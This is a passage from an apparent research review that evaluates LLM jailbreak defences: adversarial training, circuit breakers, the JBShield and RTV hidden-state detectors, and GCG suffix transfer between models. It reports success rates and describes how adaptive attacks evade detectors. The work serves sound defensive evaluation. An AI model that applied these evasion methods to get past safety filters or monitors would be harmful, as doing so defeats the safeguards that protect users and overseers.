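| | CAT | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | Latent, published model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 63.6% |
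| | Latent, retrained | 17.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| | RPO | 60% | 35% | 100% | 97.6% |
| | MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 40% |

CAT still protected Zephyr against GCG, which succeeded 5% of the time, the same rate Xhonneux and colleagues had reported. But PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with the 10% they had reported. A stronger rewriting model could explain some of the difference. On Llama-3, an attacker who tried every attack succeeded almost as often against CAT as against the undefended model.

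Latent adversarial training did better on Llama-3, but its results were hard to reproduce. When Dékány and colleagues retrained the model with the public code, attackers succeeded at least once on 67.5% of requests, compared with 40% for the published model. RPO did not appear to protect Llama-3 against GCG, and handwritten jailbreaks worked on every request. Xu and colleagues' attack had also beaten both RPO and the prompt defence PAT on most requests.

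MixAT, which trains models on paraphrased requests with shifted embeddings, was far more robust than the defences it was compared with. But the attacks in the test weren't adaptive, and one of the six uses the same paraphrasing method as MixAT's training. Some of the robustness also comes from refusing too much. The Llama-3 model trained with MixAT answered only 40% of the harmless prompts.

A further test supports Nasr and colleagues' explanation of why trained defences fail. When Dékány and colleagues found all the training attacks on the original model, instead of searching again as the model changed, the share of requests with at least one success doubled. It rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3. (Their main results give 15% for Zephyr, a difference of one request.)

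Repeated testing of this kind takes a lot of computing, so quicker tests are attractive. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) found that the results of quick tests closely tracked those of a simulated attacker during CAT training of Llama-3. It compared only four checkpoints, so quick tests may be useful for tracking one defence's progress but not for comparing different defences.

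In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested circuit breakers with an embedding-space attack, which succeeded only 15.7% and 9.6% of the time on their two models. An attacker who can set the embeddings freely should nearly always succeed, so rates this low are a reason to suspect that the attack was too weak. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to it, including judging several replies per attack, and the success rate rose to 100% on both models.

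The improved attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. Its success against circuit breakers shows that they don't stop an attacker with full access, but not how much they help against weaker attackers. Schwinn and Geisler call their attack unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models, whose users can't supply embeddings. They recommend it mainly for open models and as a sanity check. Easley and Farquhar's unrestricted attack, which broke both circuit breakers and their own LIRA defence, has the same limitation.

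That reply doesn't apply to Nasr and colleagues' attack on circuit breakers, which produced ordinary text and used no gradients, though its score did depend on the model's output probabilities. Yet *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* found that token-level attacks largely fail against circuit breakers and R2D2. Both results can be true, because a defence can stop the usual token search while fluent text still gets through every time. Resistance to GCG is therefore a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks.

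### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield is a detector that measures how closely a model's hidden states for a prompt match two directions, one typical of harmful content and one typical of jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high enough. Its developers reported that in some settings no GCG-based attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B, not even attacks modified to avoid detection.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) point out that the developers had neither described that modified attack in detail nor released its code. Derya and Sunar wrote their own version, which succeeded in 40.6% to 53.4% of cases across five set-ups. The highest rate excludes 12 of the 100 requests, for which the search produced no suffix. If those counted as failures, the rate would be 47%.

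In the same set-up, a search that tried only to weaken the model's refusals, without taking JBShield into account, succeeded on six requests out of 100. The informed search did better by lowering the harmful-content score, while the jailbreak score stayed high. This was enough because JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't fix this. Its second component, which alters the hidden states to make the model more cautious, reduced the attack's best success rate from 53.4% to 30.7%.

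Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction r_l at layer l, which is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. For three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, it computes

$$F_{l,p}=\cos\big(r_l,\,h_l^{(p)}\big)$$

where h is the hidden state of token p. These 15 numbers form a fingerprint f. RTV compares it with the fingerprints of known harmless prompts and known harmful ones:

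$$M=\min_{k\,\in\,\{\text{harmless},\,\text{harmful}\}}\sqrt{(f-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(f-\mu_k)}$$

Here μ_k is the average fingerprint of group k, and the matrix Σ_k describes how the group's fingerprints vary. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to deviations where the group's fingerprints are usually close together. RTV flags a prompt if M is too large, meaning the prompt resembles neither group. RTV does not flag a plainly harmful request, which the model is expected to refuse.

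With a threshold set for about 5% false alarms, RTV detected all 164 prompts designed to fool JBShield. It detected 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, but only 72% of AutoDAN's and 58% of PAIR's. JBShield did better on these three, with 98%, 97% and 77%, but unlike RTV, it needs examples of each kind of attack. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so false alarms may be more common on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, as Zhang and colleagues found for two other detectors.

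Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. RTV did much better than JBShield, but Derya and Sunar built RTV themselves and tested it on one model with a limited search. The successful attacks used less than a third of the allowed steps on average, so allowing slightly more steps might not produce many more successes.

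They attribute the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. Weakening a refusal, they say, pushes the hidden state in one direction, and imitating a harmless prompt pushes it in the opposite direction. But they define the refusal direction as the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts, so moving away from the harmful side should both weaken the refusal and make the prompt look more harmless. The prompts that fooled JBShield lay between the harmful and harmless groups at the layer they targeted, as if they had moved only part of the way from one to the other. Every prompt that escaped RTV also got past the model's refusals, which is hard to reconcile with a strong conflict. The attacker may simply have trouble matching 15 numbers with a short string of tokens, and a better search could make that easier.

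Bailey and colleagues had earlier bypassed detectors that apply the same distance measure to raw hidden states, which is another reason for caution. Derya and Sunar reply that this attack needs access to the embeddings, and they leave testing it on RTV to future work.

### Models whose gradients are hidden

An attacker can target a closed model by transferring a string found on another model or by searching with only the target's replies. Most recent studies of token attacks look at transfer. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, which used only replies, worked against two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini.

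In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open chat models of about seven billion parameters and tried each string on the other four. They tested each string in two positions, before the request and after it, and counted a success if either version worked. The table gives results for strings optimised as suffixes, with the model used for the search on the left.

| Searched on | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
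|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% | 52% |
| Mistral | 13% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama-2 | 25% | 5% | 59% | 41% | 73% |
| Vicuna | 12% | 1% | 44% | 0% | 97% |

Transfer depended far more on the target model than on the source model. No strings transferred to Llama-2 and almost none to Qwen, while strings from every model often worked on Vicuna. Transfer also depended on position, succeeding on Vicuna only 15% to 25% of the time when the string stayed in its original place after the request. A defence that mainly protects the end of a prompt, such as He and colleagues' repair of the last few tokens, could miss attacks at the beginning.

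But the strings may have contributed little to some of these successes. Eddoubi and colleagues don't report how often the models answered the same requests with random tokens or no added text. Some open models comply with most harmful requests even without an attack, as undefended Zephyr did with 85% of them in *MixAT*. Trying two positions also gives the attacker two chances to succeed.

Results on closed models depend heavily on the model's age. Xu and colleagues optimised a suffix on Vicuna that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but did much worse on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SALSA* (2026) uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as its closed targets, so a high success rate on either would be weak evidence about current systems. Among newer models, the strings tested in *Faster-GCG* rarely worked on Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini but worked more often on Claude Sonnet 4.

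Attack strings transfer better between related models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised GCG injections on Qwen3-4B, where strings made for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time. The same strings succeeded 24.7% of the time on Qwen3-32B and 24.4% on Qwen3-235B, but only 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Strings made to work across tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini. These attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but the pattern suggests that a company that publishes a small version of its closed model could be helping attackers find strings that work on the closed model.

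Retraining a model can stop attacks from transferring between it and the original, even though the two have much in common. *Snare* (2026) compared ordinary models with copies that had the TrapSuffix defence, and almost no suffix worked on both. However, TrapSuffix trains on random suffixes, so other defences may not change a model's responses to gibberish as much. Dékány and colleagues also found that attacks transfer less well when adversarially trained models are involved. Poor transfer does not protect a model from an attacker who searches using that model's own replies.

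These findings are hard to connect to defences that companies use. At least four of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke come from large developers. Google's Model Armor and Meta's PromptGuard are filters outside the main model, Microsoft's Spotlighting changes the prompt, and Meta's MetaSecAlign retrains the model on examples of prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues name no commercial model that relies on rearranged embeddings or altered gradients. When an adversarial string fails on a closed model, an outside tester can't tell whether a filter caught it, safety training stopped it, or it didn't suit that model. Low transfer rates are therefore not evidence that changing embeddings or gradients works.
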